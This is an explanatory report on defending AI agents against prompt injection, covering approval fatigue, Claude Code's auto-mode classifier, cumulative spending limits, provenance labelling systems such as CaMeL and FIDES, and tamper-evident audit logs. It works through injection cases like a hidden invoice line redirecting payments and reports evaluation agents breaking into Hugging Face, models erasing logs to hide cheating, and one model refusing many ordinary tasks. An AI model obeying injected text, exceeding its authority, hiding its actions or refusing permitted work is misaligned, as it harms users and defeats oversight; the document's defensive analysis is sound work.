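Conseca keeps the policy writer away from untrusted text, so some policies will be wrong for the task. Progent lets the policy writer read tool results but requires approval for anything that widens the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticises Progent for relying on careful prompting during updates and proposes that an isolated second model review them. The solver addresses part of this criticism, because it prevents a manipulated update from adding a permission without approval.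 Conseca's approach seems better for paying an invoice, and Progent's for the to-do list, as long as someone reads the approval requests properly.

### How well people check

A person who approves calls can let through a bad call or refuse a good one, just as any other check can, though people often treat human approval as the safe option when a rule cannot decide.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts, and the company's later figure, from August 2026, is 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't show that users are careless. Measuring how many dangerous commands users miss requires showing them commands that are known to be dangerous.

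In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default. The figure may well be higher for people protecting their own work, but it would have to be several times higher for manual approval to serve as the main defence. The fall during a session is also what we would expect if people had stopped reading.

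NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it with an attack on logins. Some companies send a notification to an employee's phone whenever someone tries to sign in with her password. An attacker who has the password can trigger notifications repeatedly until she approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks too often trains its user to approve requests for the same reason. An approval then no longer serves as a record that the user agreed to the action.

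One remedy is to ask once about a whole plan. NIST mentions approved "flight plans". Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts, so they evidently pay more attention to plans. They may reject plans because the engineering is bad, not because the plans are unsafe, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch. A plan protects the user only if an enforcement point blocks calls that depart from it. As with a token for a single payment, Alice would have to approve the plan, including the amount, before the model reads the invoice.

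### Automatic classifiers

A different remedy is to have a second model, a classifier, judge each call. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. Reading files and searching need no approval. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because a developer can review and undo them. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and most other actions go to the classifier.

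The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the results of those calls, which could contain injected instructions, or the agent's explanations, which might persuade it. It also checks the task when the agent creates a sub-agent. This check is needed because the first agent's instructions appear inside the sub-agent where a user's request would be, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorized.

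A fast first stage decides whether to flag a call, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged ones. Anthropic measured both kinds of error in an earlier version:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous calls allowed (52 real cases) | Data theft allowed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

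The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous calls. If ten calls in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier with both stages would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. Blocking those harmless calls is tolerable because the agent usually only has to make another attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

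The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

In the August study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Some of the attacks in the second test were ones Anthropic had never seen, which makes the improvement more convincing.

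In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, where automatic review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

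An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, was much less favourable. It used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted target or extent of the action was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the paper found that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 such scenarios. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so this is not the rate for ordinary work. But many of the misses were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. That problem was incomplete mediation, which a better classifier would not have fixed.

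These figures support using auto mode instead of a tired person clicking "approve", but not instead of careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems. For payments, a written rule is the better first check, because it gives the same answer every time and there are only a few values to compare. A classifier is more useful for shell commands, because nobody could list all the dangerous ones in advance.

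### Permitted calls that add up

The rules in ScopeGate and Progent apply to one call at a time. ScopeGate caps each payment separately, and a Progent condition can refer only to the arguments of the current call. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the same weakness in Conseca, noting that emails that are harmless individually can do harm by flooding an inbox.

Suppose the operator of Alice's assistant allows any payee, because she has many suppliers, but limits each payment to $480. This rule blocks the $4,800 payment. If the hidden line asks for ten payments of $480 instead, every one passes and the stranger receives the same $4,800. The operator needs a cumulative limit for the task as well:

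```
allow the payment only if
  total already approved for this task + this amount <= 480
```

The first payment brings the total to $480. The second would bring it to $960, so the check blocks it and the eight that follow. This reduces Alice's possible loss from $4,800 to $480, but the first payment could still go to the stranger, and the check would then block the real payment to her supplier. The rule therefore also has to specify the payee, using an account number that did not come from the invoice.

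A cumulative limit requires the system to keep a record of earlier calls. As with Omar's travel budget, all the agents working on a task have to share one total, and the system has to update it before it releases each payment. If a payment fails, the system should subtract the amount from the total, but only after confirming that no money moved. A new session must not reset the total to zero, or an attacker could spread the payments over several sessions.

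The payments server is a good place to keep the total, because it receives every payment that the plugin makes from Alice's account. The host has to send the server the $480 limit, for instance inside the token, along with an identifier for the task.

Limits on total spending are easy to check because dollar amounts can be added. A system can also count emails, but the right limit depends on the task, since 200 messages might be an attack or invitations to a conference. No simple total works for information that becomes sensitive when combined, such as the colleagues' travel bookings that together reveal a planned takeover. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest rules about sequences of actions, such as allowing a reply only if the sender asked for one, but warn that these rules are hard to design because a sequence can be any length. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the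 main gaps in existing systems.

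## Tracing which text led to a call

A cumulative limit can stop ten payments of $480, but it doesn't check whether the account number came from Alice's records or from a stranger. To check that, a system needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what influenced it.

### Borrowed authority

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. Alice's assistant is meant to pay bills, so the hidden line in her invoice needs no jailbreak, and the payment is wrong only because of who requested it.

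This makes prompt injection a failure of attribution. In Surapani and colleagues' terms, the agent treats untrusted content from the bottom layer of the hierarchy as if it had the authority of the top layer.

Suppose Alice did want to send $4,800 to that account. Her assistant would send the payments server the same tool name, account, amount and token as it does when it obeys the hidden line. Checking the token could not distinguish the two requests, because they differ only in what the model had read. The four attribution rules cannot distinguish them either, for the same reason.

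### Training the model to rank its sources

One remedy is to train the model to give text more or less authority depending on its source. The developer shows the model examples in which a tool result contains an instruction, and rewards it for continuing with the user's task.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions from OpenAI first, then those from developers, then those from users. Tool outputs, quoted text and attached files have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user can give them authority, for example by asking the model to carry out a to-do list in a file. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly distinguishes Claude's principals from other inputs, such as documents and search results. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should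 consider them when deciding how to help but not treat them as commands.

Both documents give the right answer for Alice's invoice, but the model has to apply the ranking correctly every time. Training makes this more likely without guaranteeing it.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness (2025)* gives a small example with Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo. Training on good examples reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.24% to 0.91%, and further training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced it to zero. The model also completed slightly more of its tasks under attack than before.

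Newer models resist many standard attacks without any outside defence. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo so that one agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% |
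| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% |

The low figures may have causes other than resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of its ordinary tasks, so it may often have been too weak to carry out the attacker's task either. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may be due to the particular attacks in the benchmark, since attackers who adapt their wording have had some success against every leading model tested.

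A different set of attacks can give a very different result. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, gave way to almost a fifth of the attacks in the Trajectory Labs tests when it ran without automatic review. Even the 0.09% average for Anthropic's latest models matters if an attacker can keep trying. With a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59

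A message that fails against a model once will probably fail again if it is resent, so real attempts are not independent. But an attacker can vary the wording, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nasr and colleagues whose attacks defeated a combination of two training methods every time, and twelve other defences almost as easily. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that SecAlign 70B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, failed on 17.5% of newly generated attacks. A recent model with no special defence did equally badly on them, although it had resisted every older attack in the comparison.

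### Enforcing the ranking outside the model

The other remedy is to build the system so that untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses the actions. Simon Willison proposed a design of this kind in 2023, with one model that plans and another that reads. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds labels and policy checks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For Alice's errand, it would do the following:

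1. A planning model reads Alice's request and the tool descriptions, but none of her mail. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the invoice in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. When the plan needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, the reader. The reader has no tools and can only return a value, such as an account number.
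4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The plan might look like this:

```
invoice = read_message("latest invoice from the supplier")
account = ask_reader("Which account should be paid?", invoice)
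send_payment(account, amount=480)
```

The hidden line cannot add a second payment or change the amount, because the plan fixed both before anyone opened the invoice. It can still make the reader return the stranger's account number, so separating the two models would reduce the theft from $4,800 to $480 but not prevent it.

The account number carries the label "from the invoice", but the payment rule accepts only accounts from the supplier record, a list that Alice keeps herself, so the interpreter refuses the call. If the plan had looked up the account in the supplier record instead, the $480 would have gone to the right account regardless of what the invoice contained.

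CaMeL's rule checks only the source of the value, so it still works when Alice adds a supplier to her record. A policy on argument values would instead need a list of the permitted accounts.

CaMeL detects the bad plan only when execution reaches the payment. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every path the plan could take, and a model checker searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. One rule forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data. If the model checker finds a path that breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of it and can try again. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

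Planning without seeing the data also has a practical drawback. The planning model must know the format of tool results in advance, because the program has to extract values from results that do not exist yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks.

### FIDES: planning one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES lets the planning model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, but replaces any untrusted part of that result with a variable name. In Alice's case, the planning model might see that a message had arrived from the supplier, with a name such as `#read_message_0.body` in place of the text.

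The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or ask an isolated model a question about them. It can also open the variable, but then the whole conversation becomes untrusted.

Each label records whether data is trusted and who may read it. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Ana, Ben, Carol} ⊔ {Ben, Carol, Dan} = {Ben, Carol}

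The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for this combination. In the second line, the sets contain the permitted readers of two documents, so only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both.

FIDES has two basic rules. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. A message may be sent only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents. The operator can combine or relax these rules for each tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

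Some tasks require the planning model to use information from untrusted data. If a user asks for a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the planning model's next step depends on whether the email contains a request. FIDES can have the isolated model read the email and pass only a yes-or-no answer to the planning model. An attacker could make that answer wrong but could not use it to give the planning model a new instruction.

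Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without attacks, the agents completed these shares of their tasks:

| Tasks | No protection | Labels and policy checks, nothing hidden | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks on the unprotected agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. These counts exclude cases the benchmark wrongly scored as successes.

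The zero is less impressive than it looks. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so the researchers added them, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a sensible way to test whether the rules work, but a real operator doesn't know in advance where the attacks will be.

A better model recovered some of the lost tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

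### How much work the protection costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with their own system, Randori. Randori also separates planning from reading, but it runs in a programming language whose label rules the researchers have proved sound.

| System | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
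|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 432 | 31 of 48 |

CaMeL completed 18 tasks with both models once its policies were on, which suggests that the policies, not the models, caused most of the failures. The attack counts also make every system in the table look better than it is. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that would never appear in the user's plan, so planning in advance was usually enough to stop the attack, and only the other 47 combinations test the labels.

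Two more tests found a similar loss in completed tasks. *SecureClaw (2026)*, which presents a competing defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL let through 2.5% of the new attacks and completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, another defence, let through 7.5% and completed 90%. Every percentage in that comparison is a multiple of 2.5, so the test may have had only about 40 cases, and CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single attack.

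PromptArmor's result would be the better tradeoff for an assistant that sorts mail. CaMeL's might be better for one that can empty a bank account, though people will soon stop using an assistant that fails at most of its tasks.

CaMeL also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections (2025)* found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output with CaMeL as without a defence.

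Better models reduce part of the loss in task completion that CaMeL causes. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a set of industrial tasks and found that it lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They ran it with its policies switched off, so the drop mainly reflects the difficulty of planning without seeing the data. A better planner would not help with a task that a policy forbids.

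Kolluri and colleagues, who include several FIDES developers, object that most of these comparisons credit the unprotected agent with every task it finishes, although in practice many agents ask a person for approval before each action with consequences. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could complete without asking for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every such action completed 24.3%. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. Their new system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It gives the planning model information about the labels and rules so that the model can avoid breaking them.

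This is a good argument for labels over constant approval requests, but a weaker one for labels over an agent that runs with a classifier, which also makes few requests. The count is also based on the assumption that people approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones. In Anthropic's study, however, most testers let a dangerous command through.

### When the supplier really has changed banks

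Suppose Alice's invoice is genuine and contains a new account number because the supplier has changed banks. The number still carries the label "from the invoice", so the rule blocks it. If the plan takes the account number from the supplier record instead, the assistant sends $480 to an account that may no longer exist. The policy works correctly in both cases, but the supplier may not be paid.

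Better labels wouldn't help, because provenance shows where the number came from, not whether it is correct, and the honest and fraudulent invoices have the same provenance. Randori's two failures in the table were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation involved the same task, and that CaMeL's developers considered it outside what their system was meant to prevent.

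Someone with authority has to accept the new number. Prudentia lets the user do this by endorsing a piece of untrusted data, which means agreeing to treat it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after one decision instead of ten separate approvals.

For an invoice, Alice should endorse only the account number, after calling the supplier on a phone number she already had. If she endorsed the whole message, she would also endorse any hidden line in it. The call takes a few minutes and delays the payment, which seems reasonable for a new payee but not for every invoice.

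Randori instead lets the planning model mark certain data for endorsement when it writes the plan. The attacker can't influence that choice, because the model hasn't read anything untrusted yet. Endorsement accounts for some of Randori's advantage over CaMeL. When Garby and colleagues removed it, the share of tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%. Endorsement also made the two successful attacks possible, since the plan had endorsed the file before the attacker's version arrived.

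### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A plan written in advance can include branches, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay it today", but not steps that nobody has thought of. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too (2026)* concludes that separating the planner from the reader offers no solution when untrusted data specifies the actions themselves, as in "do what this email asks".

Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks as being of this kind, where the right steps depend on the data. This helps explain why strict policies reduce performance so much in banking.

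Even when the plan is fixed in advance, a planner can write one that lets an attacker call any tool. When Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file, with CaMeL's policies turned off, the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran.

### Labels that spread or disappear

Labels can spread until they are useless. A language model may use any part of its context in an answer, so the safe assumption is that one untrusted sentence makes everything after it untrusted. For this reason, the agent in the FIDES tests that used labels without hiding anything fell from completing 93.3% of the Slack tasks to 20.0%. Even with hiding, one unnecessary step can make the whole conversation untrusted. This happened on one Slack task when the planning model retrieved an untrusted list of all the channels, although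 the user had already named the right one.

Finer labels help, such as labelling each field of a bank transaction separately. The date and amount can be trusted because the bank recorded them, while the description remains untrusted because the sender wrote it. Another method finds which parts of the context affected an answer and generates the answer again from those parts alone, so the new answer inherits fewer labels. Costa and colleagues also consider letting a classifier mark a document as trusted, but warn that relying too much on its judgements would weaken the guarantee.

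The opposite failure is a label that disappears. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, it treated the result as trusted. They also found that a plan could leak a secret through a variable it left unchanged. Suppose a variable starts as "rich" and the plan changes it to "poor" only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs and the variable never receives a "secret" label, but its value still reveals that the balance is high. An outside attacker doesn't write the plan, so this leak requires a planning model that makes a mistake or is compromised. The first flaw is more worrying because ordinary plans routinely insert values into text.

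Labels also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies off, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack:

1. A database agent returned the applicants' details, along with an instruction that the attacker had planted in the database.
2. The main agent had its reader summarise the details, and put the summary into a written request to a notification agent.
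3. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address.

None of the agents broke its own rules, but the summary was untrusted data in the main agent and became a trusted request in the next one. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each handover into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool result, and labelled variables that the receiving planner cannot read. In their tests, with 949 attacked tasks per model, this reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero. The flaw was rare in the benchmark, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

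### Text that reaches the user

All these systems trust the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description can still mislead the planning model. They also check actions more closely than the text they show the user. FIDES treats its answer to the user as having no consequences, so an attack that only changes the answer can pass every check. For example, a hidden line in an email could make the isolated model leave that email out of a summary or return an empty summary.

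A false answer can lead to a real payment if the user acts on it. The reader might tell Alice that her supplier has changed banks and give her the stranger's account number, just as the assistant asks her to endorse it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval screens show the data's labels and origin, which the attacker cannot alter. Alice would then see that the new number came only from the invoice, and could call the supplier before agreeing.

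## Recording who did what, and on whose authority

An approval screen helps Alice only while she is deciding. If she disputes a payment a month later, her bank and the operator have to work out from records what happened. The records need to make sense to somebody who wasn't there, and that person needs a reason to believe nobody has changed them.

### What to write down

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorized. They consider these calls more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because they look legitimate. To let an outsider trace a call, its record needs:

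- the chain of principals, and what the person at the start of it asked for
- the operation, its target and its arguments
- the permission the call relied on
- the policy decision, including the rule that applied and any human approval
- the time and the result
- the sources that influenced the call

The log should also include the tool's version. The postmark-mcp package became malicious in version 1.0.16, so a log with only the package's name would not show whether an email went through a malicious version. It should also record refused calls so that someone can later check whether the refusals were correct.

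Suppose the assistant obeys the hidden line in Alice's invoice. If it pays through a service account that many users share, the log might contain only this:

```
time        10:04:12 UTC
caller      assistant-service
operation   send_payment
target      Alice's bank account
arguments   account = (the stranger's account number)
            amount = 4800 USD
result      paid
```

A full record of the same payment would look more like this:

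```
time        10:04:12 UTC
principals  Alice > operator > assistant > payments plugin 2.1
request     pay the supplier's invoice of 480 USD
operation   send_payment
target      Alice's bank account
arguments   account = (the stranger's account number)
            amount = 4800 USD
permission  token 5521, payments up to 5000 USD
decision    allowed by rule "amount <= 5000", no human approval
sources     Alice's request; invoice in message 8841
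result      paid, bank reference 90417
```

| Question | Shared-account record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| How much money moved, and where to? | $4,800 to the stranger's account | The same |
| Who asked for a payment, and of how much? | No answer | Alice, for $480 |
| Which software made the request? | Only the shared account's name | The assistant, through version 2.1 of the plugin |
| Why did the system allow it? | No answer | The amount was under $5,000 |
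| Did a person approve this transfer? | No answer | No |
| What had the model read? | No answer | Alice's request and the invoice |
| Who wrote the hidden line? | No answer | No answer, but message 8841 is a place to start |

The sources are the hardest part of the record to fill in. A host that labels its data can copy the sources from the labels, but without labels the only safe entry is the whole context.

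PROV-DM, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a vocabulary for these links. In its terms, the payment "used" an account number that "was derived from" the invoice, and the assistant "acted on behalf of" Alice. Following the "acted on behalf of" links from agent to agent gives the delegation chain. But a task with dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces a huge graph. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest.

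The host has some of this information and the payments server has the rest, so an investigator will usually have to combine at least two logs.

### Making a record hard to alter

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log file can change $4,800 to $480. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. Each new fingerprint also covers the one before it:

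hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. If somebody edits record 57 in a log of 100, every value from h₅₇ to h₁₀₀ changes. An auditor who has a copy of the original h₁₀₀ can recompute the chain and see that the new final value doesn't match it.

Unlike the HMAC in a macaroon, this calculation needs no secret key, so whoever controls the whole log can edit record 57 and recompute everything after it. The operator therefore has to send the latest value regularly to an outside recipient, such as an auditor or a public log. If it does this once an hour, it can still rewrite any records added since it last sent a value. The chain also can't show that an event was never recorded or that a record was false from the start.

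A digital signature links a record to a key, and anyone with the signer's public key can check that the record hasn't changed since it was signed. An HMAC can't settle a dispute over who produced a record, because the payments server also has the secret key and could have generated the HMAC itself.

Each party should sign its own part of the record. Alice's phone could sign her request, the operator's policy engine could sign its decision, and the host could sign the call. Surapani and colleagues describe a protocol called Human Delegation Provenance that works roughly like this. It records the person's authorization at the start of a session, and each agent then adds a signed step. An outsider can check the chain of steps offline with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier. Getting every agent to add its step is difficult when different companies wrote the software.

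The tool server can sign a receipt containing a hash of the request, the result and the time. If whoever runs the server later denies receiving a request for $4,800, the operator can produce the receipt. The receipt doesn't prove that the money moved, because the signed result could be false, whether through fraud or error. The bank's record is better evidence. A server could also make the payment and withhold the receipt, so the host should log each call before sending it to make a missing receipt noticeable. Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision advises servers to identify themselves in every result, but only with an unsigned name.

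All of these records should go somewhere the agent cannot reach. The enforcement point can use a credential that the agent doesn't have to send them to a separate machine, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the agent can erase the evidence. An agent might also erase evidence on its own. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI writes that the models involved sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide that they had cheated on a task.

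| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with an outside copy | Nobody has changed the entries since the copy | Whether the entries were true and complete |
| Signature | Somebody used this key on exactly this record | Who used the key, and what they meant |
| Tool receipt | The server acknowledged the request and reported this result | Whether the reported result is true |
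| Separate storage | Nothing by itself, but the agent can't delete entries | Whether the people running the storage are honest |

Agent software rarely includes any of this. *Delegation Without Trust* found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen provide no tamper-evident audit by default. Its findings on MCP's authorization rules are less clear, because one table marks tamper-evident audit as absent and another marks it as partly present. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking industry how to make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way.

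### What a signature says about intent

Non-repudiation means that a party cannot credibly deny having done or authorized something. Surapani and colleagues divide it into two levels. Key-holder non-repudiation proves that somebody used a particular private key, which existing cryptography does reliably. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a person understood and wanted the specific action that followed, but nobody knows how to do that in general.

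If Alice's phone signs "pay the supplier's invoice", the assistant signs a request for $4,800, and the payments server signs its receipt, every signature can be valid even though Alice never agreed to $4,800. No cryptographic record shows how the model got from her instruction to that amount, and more signatures would not provide one. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking the person for approval or proving formally that the action falls within the original instruction. A formal proof is realistic for "at most $480 to this account" but hard to imagine for "sort out my bills".

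A signature given on a screen that shows the exact amount and account is much better evidence. But someone else may have had Alice's phone, or she may have tapped without reading. NIST singles out financial transactions and health information as areas that depend on non-repudiation, so consent fatigue and shared credentials are especially harmful there.

### Linking records from different companies

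If the host's log and the payments server's log share no identifier, an investigator has to match them by time and amount. That may work for one payment of $4,800, but not for thousands of similar calls from agents working at the same time.

A trace identifier is a number that every request belonging to one task carries. Model Context Protocol's 2026 revision documents where to put it in a request, following the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting this kind of data. The main field, `traceparent`, looks like this:

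```
00-7c1e0d5fa2b94c3d8e6f1a2b3c4d5e6f-1a2b3c4d5e6f7081-01
```

The long number identifies the whole task, and the shorter one after it identifies the step that sent the request. If the mail server, the payments server and the host all log the long number, an investigator can match their entries. The revision also deprecates MCP's own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry as one replacement.

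Programmers developed tracing to find slow or broken services, and it is weaker as evidence. The field isn't signed, so any program along the way can drop or replace it. Many systems keep only a sample of traces, and the field's last two digits indicate whether the sender may have recorded this one. A sample is enough to find a slow server, but it may not include the payment that Alice disputes. The companies must also keep their logs long enough and be willing to share them.

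Even a complete trace can leave out the purpose of a task. In Omar's case, it would connect the hotel booking to his trip, but it would show that he had asked for a refundable room only if the travel assistant had logged his request.

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and Strata, which sells identity software and so has an interest in the result. Only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The figure probably makes practice look worse than it is, because it counts organisations that could do this nearly everywhere as failing. Those organisations are still exposed, though, since an attacker needs only one environment where actions can't be traced.

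Outside services also need to know which agent is making a request and whom to contact if it misbehaves. MCP clients should now identify themselves on each request, but this information is self-reported and doesn't prove who they are. Ordinary websites often receive even less information, especially when an agent logs in with its user's password.

A better identifier would contain the operator's name, an address for reporting incidents and a code for the task, all signed by the operator. The website wouldn't need Alice's name, because the operator could use the code to look her up. However, a website that can recognise agents can also block them, so operators have a reason not to identify their agents unless the law or a contract requires it.

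### The privacy cost

A complete log of Alice's errand contains her request, her supplier's invoice and details of her token. Over a year, the operator would collect much of her correspondence, and an attacker might find the log more valuable than her mailbox. Surapani and colleagues list several ways to reduce the risk, including encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and deleting data on a schedule.

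The operator could also log a hash of the invoice instead of its text. If Alice later produced the invoice, anyone could use the hash to check that it was the one the model had read. But if everyone had deleted the invoice, no one could recover the hidden line from the hash. Hashing is also a bad way to hide short values. An attacker could hash every amount up to $5,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one matched, so those fields need encryption or a hash that uses a secret key.

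Trace data can leak information too. OpenTelemetry's `baggage` field carries labels from one service to the next, and MCP's conventions now include it. An operator that puts Alice's name in this field to make its own logs easier to search could send it to every company in the chain.

### How long attribution took in two incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, mostly between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and used language models to reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days, but it still didn't know which model the agents ran on.

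OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI, with no apparent link to the attack. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

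The matching credentials served as an unplanned trace identifier. Hugging Face's log was enough to establish what had happened, but identifying who was responsible also required another company's log and someone there who thought to call.

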